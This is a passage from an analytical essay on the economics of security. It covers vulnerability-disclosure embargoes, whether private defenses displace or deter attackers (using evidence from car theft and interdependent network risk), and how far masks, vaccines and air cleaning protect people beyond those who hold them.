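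An older arrangement, the linux-distros mailing list, uses early access to help many more people. Its members are distributions, the organizations that package Linux for users, including volunteer projects such as Debian. Membership is free, and the list has long capped embargoes at 14 days. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, explains that projects contact the list after fixing a flaw so that distributions can prepare and test their updates before the flaw is made public.

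In the example, suppose that preparing and testing updates takes five of the seven days. If distributors do that work under embargo, all 1,000 machines can install the fix two days after publication. Each is then exposed for one day, for a total of 1,000 machine-days. This saves 5,000 machine-days, compared with 1,200 when the members' 200 machines had early access. Coopersmith hopes that Akrites will use the existing list for software that distributions carry, and Perron says his team is looking into it. Much other software reaches users without going through a distribution and may need a different process.

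### How embargoes fail

Each additional member could leak the secret, as the Akrites letter acknowledges. If each organization independently has a 99 percent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 98 percent for two organizations but only 79 percent for 24. Athena has more than two dozen members. A repaired build can also reveal the secret, because anyone who obtains one can compare it with the public version. Opening a subscription to more organizations makes access fairer but also helps attackers join under false names.

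Open-source development makes secrecy harder still, because much of the work happens in public. Jericho's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* describes the case of Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw that its finder had reported privately. The code change that fixed it was public but not labeled as a security fix. A well-known researcher posted a link to the change without comment. Another researcher, who didn't know about the embargo, worked out what the change was for, wrote an exploit and published it on May 7, 2026, five days before the embargo was due to end.

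An embargo also fails if someone else finds the same flaw. Jericho recalls a Windows flaw from 2009 that at least six researchers found independently, and expects AI tools to make such duplicate discoveries more common. Some evidence already supports this. In May, Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds, called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws, according to Poireault. By August, Akrites had received thousands of reports, an estimated 30 percent of them duplicates.

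Those duplicates come from people who report the flaws they find, which attackers don't do. Attackers may also use weaker models or search different code, so 30 percent is not an estimate of how often they will find an embargoed flaw. But the break-even point in the example was only 7 percent, so a rate well below 30 percent could still make a 30-day embargo harmful to the public.

Jericho also cites tests by the security company Aisle, in which small, cheap models identified several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased as Mythos Preview's finds. Aisle had given the models the relevant pieces of code, which made the task far easier than searching an entire program. The tests show that cheap models can recognize such flaws, but not that they would have found them without that help.

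The broken embargoes in Jericho's account are better evidence for keeping embargoes short and the number of participants small than for concluding that embargoes no longer work, since a list of failures cannot show how many others held. The linux-distros list fits both limits better than a coalition that keeps adding members does.

### Two unpublished figures

Saini accepts that the case for secrecy is "not obviously wrong" but objects that paying customers get fixes first for software that everyone else also relies on, and that repairs to the public version become a by-product of repairs for customers. Saini thinks it is too early to tell whether the promises to return fixes will prevent this. Two figures would help to settle the question, according to Saini: how long a fix takes to reach the public project after a member receives the repaired build, and what share of findings the original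 project ever merges. No vendor was publishing either figure when Saini wrote.

By late November Chainguard had a stated policy of 30 days, but that doesn't show how long members' head start has been in practice. Chainguard reported at Athena's launch in mid-June that it had already shipped more than 2,000 patches, and it dates the start of Athena's disclosures to September 28, about 15 weeks later. If some of the June patches were for flaws that stayed secret until September 28, members had a head start of more than three months. The 30-day limit may be newer than those patches or may run from a later step, so these dates don't show that Chainguard exceeded it, but they are a reason to want the actual figure.

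The share of findings merged matters more than the delay. After a delay of 30 days, outsiders at least get the fix. If the original project never merges it, they and every attacker may learn of the flaw, and outsiders will have no official update to install. In July, Chainguard's *Expanding Athena* put the share of findings that reach the original project at about 6 percent for "one major program". It did not name the program, but Anthropic's count in May gave the same percentage. Chainguard estimated that even well-run coordinated disclosure might reach only half of the projects, because many maintainers have moved on or cannot keep up.

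Athena's patch files for older versions would help here, as would Akrites's offer to maintain abandoned packages. But the totals published so far mostly cover work done for members and customers. Chainguard reported 21,175 validated flaws in November, and IBM reported more than 400 fixes in October. Neither company says how many fixes the original projects have merged.

### Security as a public responsibility

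Taddeo's argument for treating robustness as a public good applies directly to these schemes. Patching a flaw that a malicious file could trigger makes a system more robust, because the system then keeps working when it receives faulty input.

Taddeo notes that "public good" is an economic term, and a good does not become one because it is important. But a society can decide to provide something as if it were a public good, as it does with traffic lights, because so much depends on it. Critical services and daily routines depend on robust systems, but competition pushes manufacturers to make them less robust. For example, a maker of cheap connected devices may skip testing to keep the price down.

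Under this approach, security need not be free, but access to it must not depend on ability to pay. Everyone should have technology robust enough for its purpose. Governments would set standards, organize testing and certification, and pay some of the cost. Companies would have to design sound products, and users would have to take basic care. Taddeo expects that sharing responsibility would also encourage companies to tell each other about flaws in the software they have in common, which could shrink the market for undisclosed flaws.

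By that standard, charging for a backport may be acceptable if users have an affordable way to upgrade. The Windows 10 fee is harder to justify for someone whose computer cannot run the newer system. An embargo that gives paying members a month's head start is not acceptable unless it also makes outsiders safer, for instance by giving security companies time to block attacks on them.

In August and Tunca's model, a vendor that profits from exclusion may spend too little on making its software safe, which supports part of this view. But subscriptions give IBM a reason to repair old versions that volunteers have abandoned, and a rule making every such fix free would remove that reason unless public money replaced the lost income. Taddeo at least recognizes this problem by proposing to share costs, but does not say how much governments should pay or which old versions deserve support.

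Microsoft's logs are harder to reconcile with Taddeo's argument against treating threat detection as a public good. Taddeo considers detection inessential to a system's security, yet the State Department discovered the 2023 break-in only because it had detailed logs. Microsoft could give other customers equally detailed logs of their own accounts without letting any outsider read their email. Taddeo's privacy objection is persuasive against monitoring the public for its own protection, but much weaker against giving customers the logs they need to detect a break-in.

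## What happens to everyone else when only some have a private defense?

A private defense can leave people who lack it worse or better off, although the case for letting everyone hold defensive AI treats it as affecting only its owner. They are worse off if attackers who run into a defense attack somebody unprotected instead, which economists call displacement. But if attackers cannot tell who is protected, they may attack everyone less often, and this general deterrence benefits people without a defense too. The owner of a defense also depends on others because of contagion, in which an attacker breaks into an unprotected partner and gets in from there.

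Evidence on the relative size of these effects is much better for car theft than for computing, because insurers and police count stolen cars by model and place, and manufacturers know which models have which device.

### Window bars and hidden safes

Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, distinguished precautions that a thief can see before choosing a house, such as bars on the windows, from those he discovers only once he is inside, such as a safe. In Shavell's model, a household chooses how much to spend on precautions, x, so as to minimize

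p · s(x) + x

where p is the chance of a break-in and s(x) is what the thief would take. A hidden safe lowers only s. Bars can lower s too, but they also lower the household's own p by sending the thief to another house.

Suppose each house in a town has a 20 percent chance of being burgled in a year, and a burglary would cost the household 500. Bars cost 30 a year and reduce the loss from a burglary to 450. If one household installs them, burglars mostly go elsewhere and its risk drops to 5 percent, so its expected loss falls from 100 to 22.50. But once every house has bars, no house is an easier target than the rest. If the risk settles at 18 percent, each household has an expected loss of 81 and pays 30 for bars, a total of 111, compared with 100 before anyone had bars. No household can safely stop paying, because a house without bars would be the easiest target in town.

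Now suppose a hidden safe costs 30 and reduces what a burglar can take to 400. A household that bought one would reduce its expected loss by only 20, so nobody buys one. If every household had a safe, burglary would pay less everywhere. If the risk of burglary fell to 12 percent as a result, each household would expect to lose 48. With the 30 for the safe, its total cost would be 78 instead of 100. Shavell shows that people acting alone always buy fewer hidden precautions than would be best for potential victims as a group, but may buy either too many visible ones or too few.

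A burglar alarm's effect on the neighbors can depend on whether burglars can see it. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, note that an alarm with a sign outside makes burglars look for another house, while one silently connected to the police station may discourage burglary across the neighborhood. A visible alarm need not be real. Richard Zeckhauser, co-author of the study of military alliances, once put a phony alarm panel with a red light on the outside of his house. He later bought a real system but believes the phony panel still works.

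Shavell does not count stolen goods as a loss to society, because the thief gains what the victim loses. That assumption fits computer attacks poorly. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, put the economic losses from the 2017 WannaCry attack at more than $4 billion, though victims paid the attackers only about $250,000. When attackers destroy so much more than they take, preventing an attack saves society far more than the effort the attackers would have spent on it.

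Moving an attack to someone else can still reduce total harm if the new victim would lose less. *“Eggshell” Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* argues that this may be common, because the people whom a crime would hurt most tend to take the most precautions. The argument seems doubtful for computers, because a small hospital could be badly harmed by a day without its systems and still have less to spend on security than an advertising agency.

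### Trackers that thieves could not see

LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had LoJack, so buying a tracker did not make that particular car less likely to be stolen. Any reduction in theft from LoJack was shared by all car owners, including those without a tracker.

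*Measuring Positive Externalities From Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) measured how much car theft fell, using data from 57 large cities between 1981 and 1994. LoJack needed the cooperation of local police, so it spread city by city, starting in Massachusetts in 1986 and reaching 12 markets by the end of 1994. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports the main result, that every three trackers installed in a central city prevented one theft a year. Theft also fell in the rest of the state, but by less, so thieves do not seem to have just moved to the suburbs. Rates of other crimes hardly changed.

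Five years after LoJack entered a market, only about 2 percent of cars there had a tracker. Such a small share could matter because professional thieves take many cars to the same "chop shop" to be cut up for parts. *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, calculates that if 3 percent of cars have trackers, a shop that handles 50 stolen cars has a 78 percent chance of receiving at least one with a tracker, and a shop that handles 100 has a 95 percent chance. One signal can lead the police to the whole operation, and in Los Angeles alone LoJack led to the breakup of 53 chop shops.

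LoJack did help its owners. Police recovered 95 percent of stolen cars that had it, compared with roughly 60 percent of stolen cars overall, and the average loss per theft was about $1,000 instead of $4,000. But Ayres and Levitt estimated that owners and their insurers received less than 10 percent of the total benefit. They also estimated that in high-crime areas, one more tracker was worth as much as 15 times its cost to society. Insurance discounts were far too small to make up for the benefit that went to other people, so people bought too few trackers.

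*Reducing criminal opportunity*, a later UK Home Office study (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), suggests some caution about the size of the effect. It compared the year LoJack arrived in each of ten US states with the year car theft peaked there. In four of the ten, theft peaked before LoJack arrived, and in states without LoJack it peaked in 1991 on average, so something else was clearly reducing car theft too. In Boston, however, theft began to fall in 1986, the year LoJack appeared, while violent crime kept rising until 1991. LoJack probably did reduce theft there, even if it did not cause the national decline.

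### The same tracker on known models

In Mexico, thieves knew which cars to avoid. Ford had an exclusive deal to install LoJack trackers in certain models sold in four states, which included Mexico City and Guadalajara, and its dealers advertised this heavily. In the rest of the country, Ford sold the same models without trackers at the same price.

Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' reports of every theft from 1999 to 2004 to compare each group of cars with its own record before the program, allowing for trends in each state. The usual method would be to compare states that had the program with those that didn't. If thieves had moved to the other states, though, theft there would have risen, and that comparison would have made LoJack look more effective than it was.

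| | Thefts a year before LoJack | Change after LoJack |
|---|---|---|
| Equipped models, covered states | 247 | −119 (−48%) |
| Same models, other states | 42 | +22 (+52%) |
| Other models, covered states | 3,873 | −298 (−8%), not statistically significant |
| Other models, other states | 824 | +42 (+5%), not statistically significant |

The 22 additional thefts equal 18 percent of the 119 that LoJack prevented. Most of the increase was in nearby states, where the risk to these models rose by 156 percent. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes this to many thieves supplying a market in parts for particular models, so that a thief who needed a Ford Windstar would travel to find one.

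Displacement may have been larger than 18 percent. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear evidence that thieves switched to other models, but the estimate is very imprecise. Within the usual margin of error, the change in thefts of other models in the covered states could be anywhere from a fall of about 760 a year to a rise of about 165. Thieves could have made up for all 119 prevented thefts by stealing other models, and the data would not clearly show it.

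After a car's first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the LoJack service, and about 60 percent did. Thieves could no longer tell which cars had it. The risk of theft was then 44 percent lower than without LoJack, compared with 51 percent lower in the first year. Owners who stopped paying were apparently still protected by those who paid, unless thieves didn't know that subscriptions could lapse.

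Both countries had the same tracker, and much of the difference in its effect on other people seems to come from whether thieves knew which cars had it. Policing and the market for stolen parts also differed, so the comparison isn't perfect. Even in Mexico, where the tracker harmed people who didn't have it, the measured increase in theft was much smaller than the decrease.

### When half the cars are protected

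Electronic immobilizers, which stop an engine from starting without the correct key, spread much further than LoJack. Many thieves avoided them by choosing older cars. Morgan and colleagues found that this rarely cancelled out the benefit completely, but it could do so for years. In Australia, theft kept rising until 2001, about a decade after the first immobilizers appeared, because so many unprotected cars were still on the road.

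Immobilizers took an estimated eight to 14 years to reach half of all vehicles in the seven countries studied. Over the next five years, recorded thefts fell by 34 to 46 percent in each country. Theft in England and Wales had already fallen by a third in the previous five years, so the decline there began before immobilizers reached half of vehicles. But theft had been rising in Sweden and Australia.

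The European Union sped up adoption by requiring immobilizers in all new cars from 1998. *The engine immobiliser* estimates that the devices reduced car theft by 40 percent, after accounting for thefts that moved to cars without them. Manufacturers had to fit 34 cars at 50 euros each to prevent one theft, a total of 1,700 euros. Owners of older cars rarely added immobilizers. Morgan and colleagues think a rule covering all cars, not only new ones, might have prevented more crime by leaving thieves fewer easy targets.

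Some of the remaining thieves turned to worse crimes. If a car would not start without its key, they broke into the owner's house to get the key or took it by force. A defense can therefore reduce the number of attacks while making some of the rest more harmful, including to the defense's owners.

### When a partner is unprotected

An intruder who breaks into one computer network can move on to others that trust it, whereas the theft of one car does not spread to other cars. Kunreuther and Heal developed their model of this problem for airlines. An airline that screens its own luggage can still load a bomb in a bag transferred from a less careful airline, as happened to Pan Am flight 103 in 1988.

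Suppose two firms have linked networks. Let p be the chance that an attacker breaks into an unprotected firm and harms it directly, and let q be the chance that an attacker uses an unprotected firm to get into its partner. Either kind of attack costs the victim L, and a second attack does no further damage. A defense costs c and stops every direct attack, but not an intruder who arrives through the partner.

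If its partner is protected, a firm only has to worry about direct attacks, so it gains from buying the defense when

c < pL

If its partner is unprotected, the defense is worth less, because the firm might suffer the loss anyway. It then gains only when

c < p(1 − q)L

Take p = 0.1, q = 0.2, L = 1,000 and c = 90. The first threshold is 100 and the second is 80, so the price falls between them. The expected cost to each firm is:

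| | Firm B buys the defense | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A buys the defense** | A: 90, B: 90 | A: 290, B: 100 |
| **Firm A does not** | A: 100, B: 290 | A: 280, B: 280 |

If both firms buy the defense, neither wants to drop it, because its costs would rise from 90 to 100. If neither firm has the defense, neither wants to buy it alone, because its costs would rise from 280 to 290. Both outcomes are stable, but the two firms pay 180 in total when both buy and 560 when neither does.

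A small subsidy can move the firms from the bad outcome to the good one. If someone pays 11 toward firm A's defense, A's price drops to 79 and A buys it whatever B does. Once A is protected, B buys the defense at full price, so the payment of 11 saves the firms 380. In *Interdependent Security*, a later paper with a more general model, Heal and Kunreuther look for the smallest group whose investment would lead everyone else to invest, and show that it is also the cheapest such group.

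The problem is much worse in large computer networks, because one infected machine can reach all the others. If none of the other n − 1 machines is protected, an owner gains from buying the defense only when

c < pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

In this version q cannot be larger than p, because a machine has to catch a virus before it can pass it on. With p = 0.1, q = 0.05 and L = 1,000, an owner who expects no one else to invest would pay up to 95 in a network of two machines, 63 in a network of ten, and about 0.62 in a network of 100.

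Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could solve this by refusing to deal with members who do not screen their bags. A company could similarly refuse network access to suppliers without adequate security. That would protect the company and might persuade suppliers to invest, but those that could not afford the defense would lose the company's business.

The model leaves out displacement. If firm A's defense also sent attackers to firm B, B would have more reason to buy its own, even if A's defense had left B worse off. The model also assumes that a defense does nothing against intruders who come through a partner. Software that monitors activity inside a network may catch some of these intruders, which would make the software worth buying even when partners are careless.

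### What attackers can see

Endpoint protection, such as the hospital's security software, watches each laptop and server for intruders. In AI-run monitoring, a model also reads activity records from the whole network and decides what needs a response. An attacker usually can't tell from outside whether a company has either defense, so both are more like a safe than like window bars. An outdated program on a public web server, by contrast, is easy to spot. Murphy and Stone write that scanning tools can cover the entire IPv4 address space, the older and smaller of the internet's two address systems, in a few minutes. They expect AI to get better at identifying which machines run vulnerable versions. As it does, attackers will be able to pick out more of the unprotected, which favors displacement over deterrence.

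A hidden defense deters attackers only if failure costs them something. Suppose an attempt costs an attacker 60 and a successful one pays 100. If half of all firms have a hidden defense that always works, an attempt brings in 50 on average, which is less than it costs, so the attacker leaves every firm alone, including the unprotected ones. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to 6, attacking remains profitable until 94 percent of firms are protected. Cheaper attacks therefore remove much of the benefit that unprotected firms would get from other firms' hidden defenses.

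LoJack also increased car thieves' risk of arrest, tripling the arrest rate for stolen cars that had it. Online attackers are often in another country, and Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove many of the clues that investigators use to identify them, such as reused malware and the hours they work. A blocked attack may waste only a little of their computing time.

The closest equivalent to a chop-shop raid is an alert that makes the attacker's method useless elsewhere. If endpoint software detects new malware at one company and the vendor sends its pattern to everyone, the attacker loses a tool. But vendors have reason to send the pattern to their paying customers first, as Wordfence did with its firewall rule against the WordPress attacks.

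There is little direct evidence of displacement between computers. Murphy and Stone reason from attackers' incentives and do not measure whether attackers who fail at one firm move on to another. In the WordPress attacks, attackers made millions of attempts on sites behind Wordfence's firewall, so they apparently did not check for a firewall first. That doesn't rule out displacement, since they may have spent more time on the sites where they succeeded. A study like the one in Mexico would need a well-publicized defense that only some organizations received and reliable counts of break-ins at the rest. Such counts are hard to get because many victims don't notice break-ins or don't report them.

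Displacement also happens only if attackers don't have time to attack everyone. If a gang can attack only 100 firms a year, giving up on one frees it to attack another. But if it has enough AI agents to attack every firm, one firm's defense doesn't change the number of attacks on its neighbors, who are in serious trouble with or without it.

### Organizations that were not worth attacking

Many organizations have relied on attackers being short of time. Murphy and Stone call them trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, have too few security staff and install patches slowly. Murphy and Stone contrast these with companies such as Google, which spend heavily on security and can quickly adopt new methods. A trailing-edge firm may have reasonably decided that an attacker would not bother with it.

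Murphy and Stone cite UK government survey figures suggesting that such firms are common. In 2025 only 32 percent of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Some firms without an update policy may still patch quickly because they rely on automatic updates. The figures don't show how hospitals or local governments compare with businesses.

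Murphy and Stone argue that these firms escaped because skilled attackers were scarce, and that AI will end this scarcity by doing more of the work and helping less skilled people do the rest. They also predicted that AI would shorten the time between a patch and an attack, and the tests of Mythos Preview and the attacks on WordPress support this. It is less clear whether small organizations have suffered many more successful break-ins, because the best figures are for exploits and attempts.

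When a trailing-edge organization is breached, much of the harm falls on others. In 2017 Chinese hackers stole records on about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax, and those people had no say in its security. WannaCry severely disrupted Britain's National Health Service for a day. After a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021, drivers across the American South bought gasoline in a panic. Better private defenses at these organizations would also have protected many people outside them.

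Well-defended companies can also make it harder for others to catch up. Security staff are a rival good, and Murphy and Stone point out that many countries already have too few. If attacks increased suddenly and every firm tried to hire at once, the firms that could pay most would get the available staff. Many firms invest in security only after an attack, so they would be trying to hire when staff were scarcest.

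### Who is left when more firms are protected

Suppose attackers target 100 of 1,000 firms each year, choosing at random, and a visible defense keeps them away from any firm that has it. The risk to a firm without the defense then depends on how many others have it and on what share of the diverted attacks moves to the unprotected:

| | No attacks move | 18% move, as in Mexico | All attacks move |
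|---|---|---|---|
| 500 firms protected | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| 900 firms protected | 10% | 26% | 100% |

With 18 percent displacement, protecting 900 firms reduces the total number of attacks from 100 to about 26. The group is much better off, but each of the 100 unprotected firms is more than twice as likely to be attacked as when nobody had a defense. The 18 percent rate is for cars, and it may not hold for computers or stay the same as coverage grows. The pattern only requires that some attacks move to a shrinking group of unprotected firms.

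Wider protection is more likely to help the firms left out if attackers cannot tell who has it and have something to lose by guessing wrong. It also helps them if the newly protected firms are their suppliers, customers or hosting companies, because attackers then have fewer ways in. A small unprotected firm may gain more from better security at its payroll provider than it loses from a few attacks diverted from protected firms. The most exposed organizations share no systems with protected firms and are visibly running old software.

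Like the hospital, a firm can have this protection without holding the AI. For organizations that cannot pay, subsidized access could do what 11 did for firm A. Releasing the model to everyone would mainly help firms with people who can use it. Each company's network is different, so someone has to connect the model to it, pay to run it and act on what it finds. Firms that cannot do this would still gain whenever their software suppliers used the model to ship safer products. But they would also face any attacks diverted from better-equipped firms, and attackers would have the model too.

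Access to a tool can do little by itself, as the 2017 Equifax breach shows. Equifax had a security executive and a staffed IT department, and auditors had told it years earlier to automate its patching and keep an accurate inventory of its systems. In March 2017 the US government alerted it to a flaw in Apache Struts, a free software component that already had a patch. Staff updated most systems within days but missed one old web application, which attackers used from May 13 until July 30. An AI that kept the inventory might well have found that application, but only if Equifax had connected it to the old systems that its staff had lost track of.

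## Which protections against pathogens stay with their holder?

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face and filters the air its wearer breathes in. It protects one person at a time, much as the hospital's security software protects one network. Protecting one person from a virus doesn't divert the infection to a neighbor, as window bars divert a burglar, and each infection avoided leaves one fewer person who can infect others. Buying up respirators or vaccine doses can still harm outsiders, because both are rival goods and can run out.

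The main protections differ in who benefits and in what is scarce:

| Protection | Who benefits directly | What people can copy | What is rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirator | The wearer, and people nearby if it filters exhaled air | Product design | Devices and spare filters |
| Home air filter | The household | Product design | Units, and someone to keep them running |
| Preventive drug | The person who takes it | Formula | Doses |
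| Vaccine | The recipient, and contacts if it reduces spread | Recipe | Doses, factory time and staff |
| Ventilation or ultraviolet lamps in a shared building | Everyone inside | Plans and settings | Equipment and installers |
| Early-warning sequencing | Everyone who hears the warning | Genetic sequences and software | Sampling sites, machines and lab staff |
| Screening of DNA orders | Anyone an attacker might have infected | Screening software | Staff to investigate suspicious orders |

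Even where no patent restricts the design, someone still has to make the product and get it to a person or a building.

### How many wearers protect everyone?

Epidemiologists use R₀ for the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune or protected. Suppose a fraction c of the population wears a device that prevents a share e of the infections its wearers would otherwise catch, but does nothing to stop an infected wearer from infecting others. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the average falls to

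R = R₀(1 − ce)

With R₀ = 3 and e = 0.9, coverage of 5 percent gives R = 2.87, which barely slows the outbreak. The outbreak dies out if R is below 1, because each case then leads to less than one new case on average. Setting R to 1 gives the coverage needed:

c = (1 − 1/R₀)/e

That comes to about 74 percent.

To see what non-wearers gain on the way there, let Λ be R₀ times the share of the population that eventually catches the disease. A non-wearer escapes infection with probability exp(−Λ), and a wearer, who faces a tenth of the risk at each exposure, escapes with probability exp(−0.1Λ). Solving for Λ at each level of coverage gives these results for an outbreak that runs its full course:

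| Coverage | R at the start | Non-wearers who catch it | Wearers who catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 3.00 | 94% | 25% |
| 5% | 2.87 | 93% | 24% |
| 25% | 2.33 | 88% | 19% |
| 50% | 1.65 | 71% | 12% |
| 70% | 1.11 | 23% | 3% |
| 75% | 0.98 | near 0 | near 0 |

At 5 percent coverage, the device is almost entirely a private defense. A wearer's risk drops by about 70 percentage points, and everyone else's drops by one. Non-wearers gain three times as much when coverage rises from 50 to 75 percent as they do from the first 50 percent, but at that stage the remaining people have the least reason to buy a device for their own protection. At 70 percent coverage, wearing one reduces a person's risk by only 20 points, so people who dislike wearing it may decline, leaving coverage below the level that would end the outbreak.

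The formula assumes that people wear the device at every contact, including at home, and that wearers are spread evenly through the population. If one city equips everybody and the next city nobody, the outbreak ends in the first but continues in the second. If wearers use the device for only half of their exposures, e falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and R is 1.65 even at full coverage. A disease with an R₀ of 12 would keep spreading at full coverage even with e at 0.9.

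A device that also stops a share f of the infections its wearers would pass on does more for other people. If the same people always wear it,

R = R₀[1 − c(e + f − ef)]

With e and f both at 0.9, the coverage needed drops only from 74 to 67 percent. Wearers rarely catch the disease, so they seldom have anything to pass on, while the virus keeps circulating among non-wearers. Filtering exhaled air matters much more for a weaker device. A device that prevents half of its wearers' infections can't end this outbreak even if everyone wears it, but if it also halves what infected wearers pass on, 89 percent coverage is enough.

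Far fewer devices would be needed if only infected people wore them. R again falls to 1 if 74 percent of infected people wear a device that blocks 90 percent of what they breathe out, even if nobody else wears any protection. Infected people may be only 1 percent of the population at a given moment. But they would need quick and frequent testing to learn that they were infected before they infected others.

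### Respirators on real faces

The figure of 0.9 is plausible for a good respirator that fits and stays on, but trials of respirators have found much less protection. *Reevaluating Mask Effectiveness* summarizes the main evidence, a 2023 review by the research network Cochrane. The review covered 13 randomized trials of medical masks and five of N95-type respirators. The trials found little or no effect from masks and no clear advantage for respirators over masks.

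These trials mostly tested the effect of telling people to wear something, and people do not wear it all the time. *Mechanisms Matter*, a November 2026 paper, discusses a trial in Beijing hospitals that compared wearing N95s for a whole shift with wearing them only during high-risk procedures. Someone in the second group could easily catch a virus between procedures. *Protocol*, a plan for a new review of mask research, adds that most trials measured only whether wearers became infected. They therefore missed any benefit to other people.

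Observational studies look more favorable. *Minimising the duration of N95 respirator use during hospital SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks* compared 18 hospital outbreaks and found about 72 percent fewer new infections where staff switched to N95s than where they wore surgical masks. But the outbreaks where staff switched to N95s all came after August 2022, while some of the others dated from early 2021, when fewer people were immune. In *Evidence of Face Masks and Masking Policies*, a 2025 review, 31 of 34 community studies found that masks helped. That count does not show how much masks helped, or whether the studies shared a bias.

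A respirator probably protects a careful wearer well but a whole population much less. Speakers at a workshop on bird flu said farm workers often go without one because dairy work is hot, wet and physically demanding, and because many people do not know how a tight-fitting respirator differs from a loose mask (National Academies, *Personal Protective Equipment for Influenza A(H5N1) in High-Risk Farm Settings*, 2026).

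### Ten days of masks

In 2022 the US national stockpile held about 540 million disposable N95s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* calculates that these would last the country's 50 million essential workers about ten days if each used one a day. The Center for Health Security (2025) warns that every country turns to the same few foreign supply chains during a crisis, so buying more at that point may not work.

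Reusable respirators make the shortage easier to solve. One costs $20 to $40, compared with about $1 for an N95, but lasts for thousands of shifts, so it pays for itself within weeks of daily use. Buying one for each of the 50 million workers would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, and storing them would take about 1.5 percent of the warehouse space needed for an equivalent supply of N95s. The newest models also filter exhaled air, which older ones release unfiltered.

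Governments have been slow to buy reusable respirators on that scale. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) proposed that the United States start with 200,000, enough for one in 250 essential workers, at a cost of about $10 million. Britain plans to maintain stockpiles of protective equipment as part of a £1 billion health protection strategy (Hornbeck 2026, *UK Health Security Agency to expand PPE stockpile*).

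Giving every essential worker a respirator would do little to stop an outbreak directly. These workers make up about 15 percent of Americans, so even if they wore their respirators all the time, R in the example would fall only to about 2.6. The larger benefit to everyone else would be that hospitals, power stations and food suppliers kept running. Here a private protection helps other people through the wearer's work, and that benefit doesn't depend on reaching the 74 percent threshold.

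### Cleaning the air in shared rooms

A device that cleans a room's air protects everyone in the room, whether or not they paid for it or wear protective equipment. The owner can keep people out of the building, so the cleaner air is a club good. The owner pays for the device, but much of the benefit goes to visitors, staff and the people they meet later.

Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, is a promising way to do this. At a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, it inactivates many pathogens but barely penetrates living cells in the skin and eyes. Lamps can therefore shine directly into occupied rooms without causing acute harm, according to *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*.

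The first results from care homes are striking but weak. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 homes in Denmark over six months. One home had far-UVC lamps in its common rooms, a second had them in common rooms and bedrooms, and ten had none. After adjusting for age, the rate of infections treated in hospital was 88 percent lower in the first home than in the homes without lamps. In the second it was only 31 percent lower, a difference that could easily have been chance.

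More lamps should not have produced a smaller benefit, so something else about the first home probably explains much of its result. For example, its staff cleaned the common rooms every day, while staff at the other home with lamps cleaned them weekly. The trial was not randomized, the infections counted included urinary ones, and at least one author was affiliated with the company that made the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and want a randomized trial.

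Better-controlled trials of older equipment have found much smaller effects. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) tested conventional ultraviolet units in the shared areas of four Australian care homes, switching them on and off in matched zones for more than two years. Respiratory infections were 9 percent less frequent with the units on, but the difference was not statistically significant. A further analysis of the trend over time found a statistically significant reduction of 12 percent in weekly infections.

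A British trial of portable air filters in 95 care homes found no benefit. The filters can remove up to 99 percent of the virus that causes Covid-19 from the air, but CIDRAP News' *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* reports that use varied among the homes. The researchers counted a home as compliant if it ran the filters at least 20 percent of the time. Staff mostly chose the lowest setting to reduce noise, and one resident kept switching off the nearest unit to save electricity. Two outside scientists calculated that the filters changed the air once or twice an hour, below the recommended five times. The trial therefore tested filters as busy staff used them, and it provides little evidence about well-run filters.

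A French trial should provide clearer evidence on how well ultraviolet light works. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes 848 units in 12 nursing homes. All the units are switched on, but some have a hidden filter that blocks the ultraviolet light. The homes swap between working and blocked units after the first winter, and the second winter's trial period was due to end in April 2026. Researchers also still need to measure side effects in ordinary rooms. Far-UVC light can set off reactions that produce ozone and fine particles, so Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran far-UVC lamps in a small conference room for *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*.

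### Could spread fall eighteenfold?

Vitalik Buterin's broader case for decentralized defense relies partly on such technologies. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he suggests that cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediately alerting infected people to stay home by a factor of 3, and a general boost to immunity in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5), which Buterin rounds to "perhaps 10-20x". He says this would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

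For measles, that is true only at the top of the range. Epidemiologists usually put its R₀ between 12 and 18 in a population without immunity. An eighteenfold cut would bring R to 1 or below, but a tenfold cut would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8.

The larger problem is that the multiplication assumes nearly everyone adopts all three measures. If a measure cuts transmission k-fold where people use it, and it covers a share a of all transmission, the overall cut is

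1 / (1 − a(1 − 1/k))

If adoption of each measure is unrelated to adoption of the others, the total looks like this:

| Adoption of each measure | Cleaner air | Instant testing | Stronger immunity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 7.3 |
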